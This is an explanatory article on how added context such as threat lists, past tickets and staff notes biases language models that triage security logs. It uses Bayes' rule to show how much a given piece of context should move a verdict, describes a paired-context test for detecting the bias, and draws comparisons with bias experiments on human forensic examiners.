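# How Added Context Biases Language Models' Analysis of Security Logs

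## Security logs and the context added to them

Security teams use large language models to read computer logs and judge whether suspicious activity is an attack. The model is usually given other material along with the log, which may include reports on known attackers, lists of the organisation's machines and staff, earlier decisions on similar cases, and written instructions. Logs are often hard to interpret without this context, but it can also move the model's conclusion further than its value as evidence justifies, or in the wrong direction. Researchers call this effect contextual bias.

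### Logs, alerts and triage

A log is a time-stamped record that a computer system writes about an event, such as a user logging in, a program opening a network connection or a firewall blocking one. Laptops, servers and cloud services write logs in formats that rarely match. To work with them in one place, organisations run a SIEM (security information and event management), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as a software platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies feeding tens to hundreds of billions of events a day into their SIEMs.

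The SIEM and other tools compare incoming logs with detection rules, such as "one machine has tried to reach hundreds of others within a minute", and raise an alert when something matches, so nobody has to read every log. The people who deal with the alerts form the security operations centre, or SOC. Most SOCs work in tiers, with junior analysts taking the first look and more experienced colleagues investigating whatever they pass on (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*).

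That first look is triage, and it ends when the analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, but a wrongly closed alert may never get a second look, which lets the attack continue.

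### Why most alerts are harmless

SOCs rarely let outsiders count their alerts, but the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois, did. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million of its network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The SOC's nine staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

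For alerts from 2020 onwards, the researchers could also explain much of the rest. At least 27% came from failed attacks, mostly scanning and password guessing. Another 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the rule detected what it was written to detect but the activity had a legitimate reason. Nearly a quarter remained unexplained. Interviews with 21 practitioners in *99% False Positives* suggest that benign triggers are common elsewhere too. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic concluded that most of the "false positives" these practitioners complained about were true alarms with an innocent explanation.

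The 49% figure needs careful interpretation. Of roughly 7 million benign triggers, 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the centre's defences. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring software had trouble writing its own logs, which few people would mistake for an attack. The centre also runs an unusually open network, so a bank would see a different mix.

When the base rate (the share of alerts that are real attacks) is low, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms, a point that Ndichu and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson. At the Illinois rate, ten of every 100,000 alerts belong to successful attacks. A model that catches all ten and misjudges only 1% of the others escalates about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of which are false alarms. A model that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time but misses every successful attack.

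### What a log line leaves out

Telling a benign trigger from an attack usually takes knowledge that the log does not contain. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. One SOC manager said a model kept flagging nightly backup jobs as suspicious because big encrypted transfers at night "ticked all the boxes" for data theft, and the model had no information about the company's normal routines. About half of the interviewees blamed unreliable answers on this kind of missing context. These are the interviewees' impressions, and Thurner and colleagues warn that security experts may misjudge why a language model fails.

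A field exercise with human analysts gives firmer evidence that context matters. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from the SOC's own production system. In one case, a single internal machine had triggered 15 alerts about network scanning. The machine was the company's vulnerability scanner, running as scheduled. The researchers rated the case trivial for anyone who had that context but worth investigating for anyone who didn't. All 12 analysts got it right, and eight explained it correctly, using the company's asset database and the scanner's identifier.

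In another case, a firewall rule written for developers explained the outbound connections from their machines. Eleven analysts correctly called the connections harmless, but only one could say why, and some admitted that the traffic just felt normal. A model lacks the sense of what is normal that analysts develop over months in the job, so it has only the information it is given.

Log lines carry some information of their own. Tsegai and colleagues took 225 attack alerts from a benchmark and searched for harmless activity that had produced an identical line, ignoring the timestamp and process number. They found a match for only three. At least in that dataset, an attack usually leaves some difference in the record, but it is hard to know which differences matter on a particular network.

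### Kinds of context

SOC staff use the term "enrichment" for adding outside information to security logs. Some of this information comes from outside the organisation. The simplest kind is reputation data: lists of network addresses, domains and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) that somebody has linked to attacks. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate alerts, includes a workflow for suspected account takeovers that checks every outside address in the sign-in logs against a threat feed. Threat reports are longer documents about a particular group of attackers, its usual victims and its methods. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a yearly survey by a security training organisation, 68% of respondents said they use threat intelligence when responding to incidents.

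Many such reports refer to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of "adversary tactics and techniques" based on real-world observations. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting data out of the network, and a technique is a way of doing it. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 and, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), also covers attackers' use of AI. ATT&CK gives analysts a common vocabulary, but matching an event to a technique doesn't show how often ordinary users on the same network do the same thing.

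Other context comes from inside the organization. An asset inventory lists machines with their roles and owners, and the database at the SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied also held network segments and previous activity. Identity records cover people and accounts. The account-takeover workflow in *LEGION* starts by looking up the user's profile and permissions, then fetches up to 200 sign-in events from the two days on either side of the alert. Staff data can also trigger a response, as a warning from human resources about a termination does in roughly a quarter of the SOCs that Crowley surveyed.

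Change tickets record planned work, such as a server migration or a new scanning tool. A ticket can quickly explain an alert, but often none exists. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts for no documented reason. Some were legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC.

SOCs also produce their own context. They keep their verdicts on earlier alerts and write playbooks that set out how to handle an alert, what particular machines may do and whom to call. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a security chief who proposed that a model compare each new alert with past ones and recommend what the team did last time. None of the 25 interviewees reported having such a system.

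### How context reaches the model

The most direct way to add context is through fixed fields in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Ordinary software looks up a few standard facts and attaches them to every alert. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small prototype that adds the importance of the affected machine and any threat intelligence before a model decides whether to escalate or close the alert. In one example, the model closed an alert about a suspicious user agent (the label a program uses to identify itself to a website) because the traffic came from an automated software-building system and nothing else looked malicious. The engineer who writes the prompt template decides what the model sees, and the same fields appear whether or not they are relevant to the case.

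Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) selects material separately for each question. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system like this for incident analysis. Its prompt has a fixed part, which gives the network's address ranges, domain name and key infrastructure, followed by the retrieved passages, each tagged with the name of its source file. These passages are mostly summaries of log data, but a SOC can use the same method to retrieve reports, old tickets or playbooks. Because the search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, a ticket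 about a very similar event on a different server can score highly even when it has no bearing on the current alert.

An agent is a model that runs its own searches. Tsegai and colleagues start each agent with a single alert and access to a SIEM. The agent can pull up related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, count how often something happens, look for unusual patterns, and check which host an identifier belongs to. Because it chooses what to look for and when to stop, its context depends partly on its early guesses. An agent whose first guess is a stolen password will run different searches than one whose first guess is a faulty backup job.

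Real designs mix these methods. *LEGION* assigns each alert to a prescribed workflow mainly by the product that raised it, so an alert from Microsoft's email security tool goes through the phishing workflow. That includes a ticket about someone sending company data to a personal email account, which is not phishing. The benchmark's designers chose this approach to mirror how human analysts work from how a ticket first appears.

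### Use in 2026

The main surveys count AI tools in general, so they give only an upper limit on language model use. In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of SOC operations. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it, which presumably leaves many decisions about prompts and retrieval to the vendor.

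A separate SANS survey of 536 professionals put active use of AI in cybersecurity at 78%, up from half a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). Two-thirds of the practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. RAG may be rarer than the research literature implies. It came up in almost all of the interviews by Thurner and colleagues as a way to prevent errors, but only one participant mentioned using it. Some of those interviews date from early 2025, so its use has probably grown.

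### One alert and four explanations

An invented alert shows how much the choice of context can matter. At 02:14 a service account, which is an account that programs use rather than people, logs in to a backup server and copies 40 GB to an address outside the organisation. A rule about large outbound transfers matches, and the SIEM raises an alert. Four pieces of context are available:

- a threat-list entry for the outside address
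- a past ticket for the same type of alert, which an analyst closed as harmless
- a report on a criminal group that steals backups
- a staff note that the account's administrator has resigned

The record looks like stolen data being sent to an attacker's server when the threat-list entry is the only context added to it. The entry's reliability depends on its age and on who added it. Attackers rent addresses and later abandon them, so a hosting company may since have given the one in this record to an ordinary customer.

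With the past ticket added, the same 40 GB transfer looks like a routine off-site backup. That is a reasonable guess if the earlier alert involved the same account, server and destination. But "the same type" may mean only that the same rule matched, and the analyst who closed the ticket could have been wrong or in a hurry.

The report on the criminal group provides a story in which intruders get in, copy the backups and demand a ransom. It is also the item least connected to this server, since it describes what happened at other organisations. An ordinary night-time backup would fit much of the description.

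With the staff note added, the record looks like a departing employee taking company data, although nothing in the log shows that the administrator was at a keyboard. Several colleagues may know the service account's password, or a scheduled job that the administrator set up months ago may still be running. A wrong conclusion in this case also harms a specific person.

Each item can also change what the others seem to mean. The threat-list entry starts to look like the group's own server when it appears next to the report, and the old ticket can look like an early rehearsal that somebody let pass when it appears next to the resignation. The log record still gives the same time, account, server, destination and volume. To find out what happened, an analyst would want to know who operates the outside address, whether the backup schedule has a job at 02:14, and how much data the server sends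 on a normal night, but none of the four items contains that information.

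## How to tell bias from a justified change of conclusion

An analyst who learns that the outside address in the backup-server alert is on a threat list should become more suspicious. SOCs add context for this purpose, so a model's change of verdict after the entry is added may be justified. To tell whether the change is a bias, we need a standard for how much the entry should have changed the verdict.

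### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 1% chance of an attack is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds with the context = odds without it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of context is the chance of seeing it if the alert is an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if the alert is harmless. Context that is six times as likely to appear with an attack as with a harmless alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 6. Context that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, even if it sounds alarming.

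Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log of the likelihood ratio is then the amount that the item should add to the log-odds, which *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) calls the weight of evidence. Contextual bias is whatever the model adds beyond that:

bias = (model's log-odds with the context − model's log-odds without it) − log of the likelihood ratio

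A positive result means the context moved the model too far towards "attack", and a negative one means too far towards "harmless". For irrelevant context, the ratio is 1 and its log is zero, so the whole shift is bias. The formula measures only the change, so a model that badly misjudges the bare log record can still get a result of zero if it handles the added context correctly.

The right ratio also depends on the question. The note about the administrator's resignation might help to establish who copied the data, yet be almost worthless for deciding whether the copying was a scheduled backup. (Forensic science has a similar rule that examiners should see only information relevant to their task.)

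### The backup-server alert in numbers

Suppose that 1 in 100 alerts of this type is an attack, and that the threat list flags 60% of the addresses to which attackers send data and 10% of harmless destinations. A match on the list then has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6. It raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 6:99, and the probability from 1% to about 5.7%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such alerts, 100 are attacks, and the list flags 60 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless alerts, so only 60 of the 1,050 flagged alerts, or about 6%, are attacks. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this makes false alarms the limiting factor in a detection system. With the invented figures, a list that caught every attack destination would raise the chance that a flagged alert is an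 attack to only about 9%. Cutting the list's false flags from 10% to 1% of harmless alerts would raise it to about 38%.

If a model puts the chance of an attack at 1% without the entry and 30% with it, its log-odds rise by 3.75 (in natural logarithms), but the entry justifies a rise of only 1.79. The bias is 1.96, which amounts to treating the entry as if its likelihood ratio were about 42 rather than 6. If the SOC escalates at 50%, the verdict is "harmless" both times, so anyone who looks only at verdicts will miss the bias.

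A model can also overestimate the chance of an attack by weighing the threat-list entry correctly but giving the base rate too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely models were to give various answers to arithmetic problems, then showed them a proposed answer and measured again. Under Bayes' rule, a model's initial log-odds should have a weight of 1. In all nine models tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. These figures may not apply to triage, which is a different task, but the effect could be large. A model that gave its initial log-odds a weight of 0.4 and weighed the threat-list entry correctly would put the chance of an attack at about 49%.

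### Counting copies as confirmation

Suppose three threat lists contain the address. If they gathered their information independently and are equally reliable, their combined ratio is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, and the chance of an attack rises to about 69%. But if two of the lists copied the third, they would include any address on it, dangerous or not, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 5.7%. If they copied only part of it, the chance is between 5.7% and 69%.

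Threat data circulates in this way. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors and tracked the unique domain names hidden inside. Four central vendors enriched and redistributed much of the information, while only 17% of vendors shared what they extracted. Antivirus verdicts can also depend on one another. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research that scanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year. That research found five groups of closely correlated engines, and some engines that changed their detections to match other vendors.

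Other evidence suggests that wholesale copying is uncommon. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading paid providers' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0%. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, also found little overlap between vendors across 13,308 public threat reports. However, an address on three lists is one of the few shared indicators, so low overall overlap doesn't rule out copying in its case. In the comparison of paid providers, shared indicators appeared in the second provider's feed about a month after the first's on average, which could reflect either slow copying or independent discovery.

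Agreement between similar sources can also be real confirmation. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) warns that correlated scanners can distort a majority vote, but adds that agreement between scanners with independent methods may justify more confidence. Reading the entries more closely won't always show whether they are independent. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proved that the content of reports cannot in general distinguish copies from independent confirmation, because both can produce identical reports. He also had a language model produce up to 32 reports from one source and combined them with a formula that assumed independence. The formula's range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% with 32.

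Language models differ in how much they double-count repeated evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built nearly 3,000 small puzzles in which two sources each made three reports. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated exactly how much a source's reports depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. Three perfect copies should count as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed close to the correct weights. Telling Haiku to use only one report per source improved its answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent.

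A threat-list lookup rarely includes a figure for how much the lists depend on each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a situation closer to this, using 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so much of the effect came from the variety of outlet names. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one wire story made little difference to either small model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, rejected or declined to judge every claim.

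The layout of the records can matter too. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that split or merged records without changing their content. This changed how much weight models gave the evidence, and the effect varied by model. A model may therefore reach a different verdict when a SIEM shows three list entries as separate fields than when it merges them.

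### Where bias enters

A biased verdict can start at several points between the alert and the answer, and each needs a different fix.

The search may introduce bias before the model reads anything. A RAG system that always returns the five closest passages will return five about stolen backups if the knowledge base holds enough of them, whether or not this transfer was a theft. Retrieving those passages is therefore almost no evidence of an attack. A knowledge base that contains only confirmed incidents makes this worse, because it has no harmless transfers to return.

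Context can also change how the model reads the log record. If the prompt includes the report on backup thieves, the model might describe the 40 GB transfer as "data theft" and then cite the theft as a reason to suspect the group. The report then influences the conclusion twice, once directly and once through the altered description. An analyst could detect this by asking the model to describe the record before adding any context, then comparing that description with the later one.

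Under Bayes' rule, the order of the items does not affect the final odds, but Kawada and Kellis found order effects, as their measurements had led them to expect. If each new item reduces the weight of the items before it, later items count for more. A prompt template that always puts the staff note last could give the note extra influence in every case.

Some questions contain a conclusion. "What did the departing administrator take?" presupposes a theft and a culprit, while "Was this transfer authorised?" leaves both open. Unless the person asking knows something that isn't in the records, the wording is no evidence about what happened and should not change the model's conclusion.

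Missing records are harder to interpret because they can mean different things. If the lookup worked and the address was not on the list, that is weak evidence that the activity is harmless. The list omits 40% of attack destinations and 90% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.44 and the chance of an attack falls from 1% to 0.45%. If the lookup failed because of a network fault, the ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 1%. Both outcomes can reach the model as an empty field, and agents sometimes treat an empty search as a sign that the activity is harmless. If logs from the server have disappeared, the ratio could be above 1, since intruders sometimes delete them.

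### When nobody knows the true ratio

The figures of 60% and 10% are invented. Real ones are hard to get because a SOC would have to check the list against many alerts with known outcomes, and at the Illinois centre's attack rate, even 100,000 alerts would contain only about ten attacks. Getting figures for a staff note or an old ticket is harder still, because it isn't clear which other notes or tickets should be counted with it.

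Asking the language model for the ratio doesn't solve the problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking directly for the log-ratio produced inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction. Asking separately how typical the evidence would be under each outcome worked better, but the resulting scores were only stand-ins for probabilities. How far a model shifts its conclusion is also a poor guide to the ratio. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models received 16 pieces of evidence about each scientific hypothesis. On average, the odds on the correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.7 for a version of Qwen3.

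We can still check whether a model's conclusion follows from its own estimates. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its starting probability, the probability of the evidence under each outcome, and its final probability, then compares the final probability with the result of Bayes' rule. This detects inconsistency, but a consistent model can be badly wrong. If it estimated that the threat list flagged 90% of attack destinations and 1% of harmless ones, it could apply the rule correctly and conclude that the backup alert had a 48% chance of being an attack.

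The simplest way around the unknown ratio is to add something irrelevant, such as a note that someone in an unrelated department has resigned. If the note really has no bearing on the case, the justified shift is zero. Kumar, Flint and colleagues used this approach outside security in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026). They asked models to fill in a missing "he" or "she" in a fixed sentence and changed only the sentence before it, which gave no information about the answer. Every model's choices still shifted.

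A tester can also vary the context by attaching the same closed ticket to an attack and to a harmless alert, neither related to the ticket, or by presenting two relevant items in both orders. Under Bayes' rule, neither the ticket nor the order should change the model's conclusions. Another test is to replace a threat-list entry from last week with one from five years ago. The size of the right change is unknown, but the older entry should normally raise suspicion less, so it would be a warning sign if the model became more suspicious.

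When the added context is relevant, testers can use alerts with known answers to check whether it moves verdicts towards the truth or away from it. Those answers must come from outside the SOC's routine verdicts, because the analysts who made them may have seen the same ticket or report and drawn the same wrong conclusion. The result applies only to the model tested, since Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could improve a weak model's answers and worsen a strong one's.

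### The paired-context test

All of these designs can use the same procedure, which compares each record with itself:

1. Collect a few hundred alerts from separate incidents, including both attacks and harmless activity. Fifty alerts from one misconfigured scanner tell the tester little more than one alert would.
2. Choose one piece of context and write down in advance how the verdicts ought to change. For an irrelevant item, they should not change at all.
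3. Run each record with and without the item. Start a new session each time and keep the model, settings and question the same. A third version with neutral text of similar length shows whether extra text alone has an effect.
4. Repeat every version several times without changing anything. Language models can answer the same prompt differently, and the disagreement between identical runs measures this noise.
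5. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as whether "malicious" or "harmless" comes first in the list of answers. Kumar and colleagues reversed the answer options in half of their runs.
6. Count the verdicts that changed in each direction, and compare the total with the number that changed between identical runs.
7. Record the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts, to catch shifts that never cross the line between the two answers.

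Suppose a tester adds an irrelevant staff note to 200 alerts. With the note, 24 verdicts change from harmless to malicious and 6 change the other way. The exact McNemar test uses only these 30 changed verdicts. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about 14 times in 10,000 (a p-value of about 0.0014). The share of alerts judged malicious rises by 18 out of 200, or nine percentage points.

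The test detects a push in one direction, so it can miss context that makes verdicts less stable. If the 30 changed verdicts had split 15 to 15, the p-value would be 1. Detecting this instability requires rerunning identical prompts. If the reruns also produce about 30 changes, the note has probably done nothing, but if they produce only five, the note is disrupting the model's judgment in both directions. The test can also miss a consistent push when few verdicts change. Five changes, all in the same direction, give a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

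The experiment on copied news reports used this test on its 80 false claims. Going from one report to three copies changed 52 of Llama 3.2's answers from false to true and none from true to false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 answers changed to true and 12 changed back, a difference too small to rule out chance. Metales and colleagues made 112 such comparisons and corrected for that number, because with so many, a few p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. A SOC that tests ten kinds of context on four models needs the same correction.

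A low p-value doesn't show that the change was wrong. If the tester had added a relevant threat-list entry and 20 of the 24 alerts that changed to malicious were real attacks, the same 24-to-6 split would be evidence that the entry helped.

### How closely models follow the rule

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether models' confidence changes in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o answered questions from two general-knowledge sets and one set of school mathematics problems. They answered without evidence, with a correct supporting passage, and with several other kinds of passage. Irrelevant passages were the supporting text for other questions, conflicting passages replaced the correct statements with false ones, and contradictory passages kept the correct statements and added half as many that negated them. The table gives the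 results for science questions, using the confidence the models stated.

| Added passage | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Correct | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |
| Conflicting | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Contradictory | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have left it unchanged, but GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence fell from 85% to 71%. Its accuracy also fell, so some loss of confidence was appropriate, but the irrelevant evidence had made its answers worse. The evidence for a general drop in confidence is weaker than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, and the drop was clear in one, borderline in another and undetectable in the third.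 Their significance tests also appear to compare only six averages, from two models on three sets of questions.

Both models were about as confident with contradictory passages as with clean ones. This can be reasonable on science questions, since a model's training may already cover which statements are true. But its training doesn't cover whether a particular server had a backup scheduled at 02:14, so the model should be less confident when two tickets contradict each other about it.

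Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect on confidence. The worst result came from the mathematics problems, where GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 74% to 93% when it was given incorrect working, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. A wrong but detailed explanation in an old ticket could plausibly have a similar effect on triage.

Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current ones handle explicit probabilities far better, as the puzzles with copied reports showed. Those puzzles supplied every number needed for the calculation, which a SOC's records do not. Kim and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages from a different field, such as mathematics text with a science question, disrupted the models less than irrelevant passages from the same field. A RAG search tends to return the more disruptive kind because it selects passages that resemble the alert.

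## What experiments with human forensic examiners found

Psychologists have measured contextual bias in forensic examiners. In some experiments, similar to the paired-context test, an examiner judges the same evidence twice with different information around it. The results provide a human baseline, although it is less certain than many summaries suggest.

### Fingerprints judged twice

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American, and other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake as misleading context in an experiment. Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the following year. A colleague then handed each of them a pair of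 prints and said it was the FBI's mistaken match. The pair was actually one that the expert had declared a match in a real case five years earlier.

Four of the five changed their decision, even though they were told to ignore the story. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners had already checked all five pairs without any story and judged them to be matches.

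This experiment had no control group, so it cannot show how often experts change their minds after five years even without added context. Dror and Charlton's second experiment did include a comparison, according to a slide presentation published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases. Four pairs came with ordinary background information, such as a suspect's confession, and four came with none. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions with background information and 2 of 24 without it.

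That difference could be due to chance. If background information had no effect, a gap at least as large would occur about two times in three. A single examiner made three of the six changes, and five of the six were in cases that the examiners had originally rated as difficult. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that examiners changed 17% of their judgments after hearing about a confession or an alibi. This matches the four changes out of 24, but the same examiners also changed 8% of their judgments when they heard neither.

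The slides also describe a 1987 study of hair comparison by Larry Miller, in which the difference was much larger. Fourteen examiners compared a "crime scene" hair with hairs from suspects, none of whom was the source. They wrongly declared a match in 30.4% of their responses when they had one suspect's hair, and in 3.8% when they had hairs from five suspects. A model given a report on a single criminal group is in a similar position to the examiners with one suspect.

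Later work supports the general finding, though the effect is not always in the expected direction. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that context affected both fingerprint specialists and novices, but novices more strongly. Specialists became more reluctant to declare a match. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. The effect is therefore unlikely to be confined to fingerprints, but a count of studies does not measure its size.

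### One evidence file and four background stories

Digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for evidence, is the forensic field closest to log analysis. In 2021 Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror published the field's first experiment on contextual bias. Sunde says in Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis* that 65 examiners agreed to take part and 53 finished. Most worked in Norway, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, and all had four to five hours to analyse the same 3 GB file.

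The file resembled the contents of an office computer, and the scenario was a leak of confidential information. Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces in the file, none of them complex, and counted how many each examiner reported. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* gives the results for the four groups:

- The control group received only the scenario, and found more traces than the innocence group but fewer than the weak-guilt group.
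- The innocence group also received information suggesting that the suspect was innocent, and found the fewest.
- The weak-guilt group learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage conflict, and found significantly more.
- The strong-guilt group learned that the suspect had confessed, and found about as many as the control group.

Nobody found all 11 traces. About two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and 26% found four or fewer.

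It is puzzling that the confession did not have a larger effect than the wage conflict, since it was a stronger hint of guilt. Sunde and Dror suggest that examiners found more with the weaker hint because it was ambiguous. Alternatively, examiners may have seen less need to search once they knew about a confession. The experiment had about 13 people per group, too few to settle the question.

The traces were in the file, so finding more of them was not necessarily a mistake. Judged by the number of traces found, the weak-guilt group searched more thoroughly than the others. The harm is clearer in the innocence group, whose members overlooked evidence that other examiners found. In a SOC, an analyst who hears that an account belongs to a trusted colleague might likewise stop looking too soon and miss an attack.

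Examiners given the same file and the same story also disagreed with one another. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient for which 0.80 or more is strong and below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest scores were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group, both for agreement on which traces the examiners observed. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* also reports low consistency in examiners' interpretations and conclusions. The two highest scores came from the groups with the clearest stories, so a shared story may make examiners agree more without making them more accurate.

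Many of the examiners said they had protected their objectivity by considering competing hypotheses. Most did this only in their heads, without writing the hypotheses down and testing them in a structured way. Sunde thinks this is a plausible reason why considering alternatives did not prevent bias.

### Dror's account of where bias enters

Dror has proposed eight sources of bias in expert decisions, and Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* summarises them. The first three come from the case itself, the next three from the examiner's environment and experience, and the last two from human nature. The table's right-hand column adds the nearest equivalent for a language model that reads logs.

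| Source of bias | Example from forensic work | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence itself | Disturbing images on a seized computer | Alarming words in a file name |
| Reference material | A suspect's print affects which features the examiner looks for | A report on one group of attackers |
| Contextual information | A history of heroin use leads a laboratory to test only for certain opiates | A note that an administrator has resigned |
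| Base rate | Most hangings are suicides, so an examiner overlooks a homicide | Past tickets that analysts nearly always closed as harmless |
| Organisational factors | Loyalty to one's own side | An instruction to limit escalations |
| Education and training | Training that teaches only one perspective | Training data |
| Personal factors | Motives and beliefs | No clear equivalent |
| Human cognition | Expectations shape perception | Sensitivity to the order of evidence |

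The heroin example shows that context can affect which evidence examiners collect. A laboratory that starts by testing for heroin markers may never run the test that would have revealed fentanyl, and interpreting its results fairly cannot correct for that. Similarly, an agent that suspects a stolen password and searches only sign-in logs can miss evidence in other logs.

Bias doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Dror points out in lecture slides that the outcome depends on the direction and strength of the bias and on how close the evidence is to the decision threshold. A misleading story may change an examiner's decision about a smudged print but not about a clear match. This fits the second fingerprint experiment, where most of the changes came in difficult cases.

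The sources of bias can also reinforce one another as a case moves between people. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) uses the term "bias cascade" for when bias passes from one stage to the next, and "bias snowball" for when it grows along the way. Police officers, examiners and lawyers influence one another, so their checks are more likely to fail together than independent checks would be. The same can happen in a SOC when a junior analyst writes "probably data theft" on a ticket and a senior colleague reads that before opening the logs.

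### Which information an examiner should use

The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US government on forensic practice, said in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that examiners should rely only on task-relevant information. It defined this as the information a competent analyst needs to draw conclusions about the question asked from the submitted physical evidence, using an accepted method.

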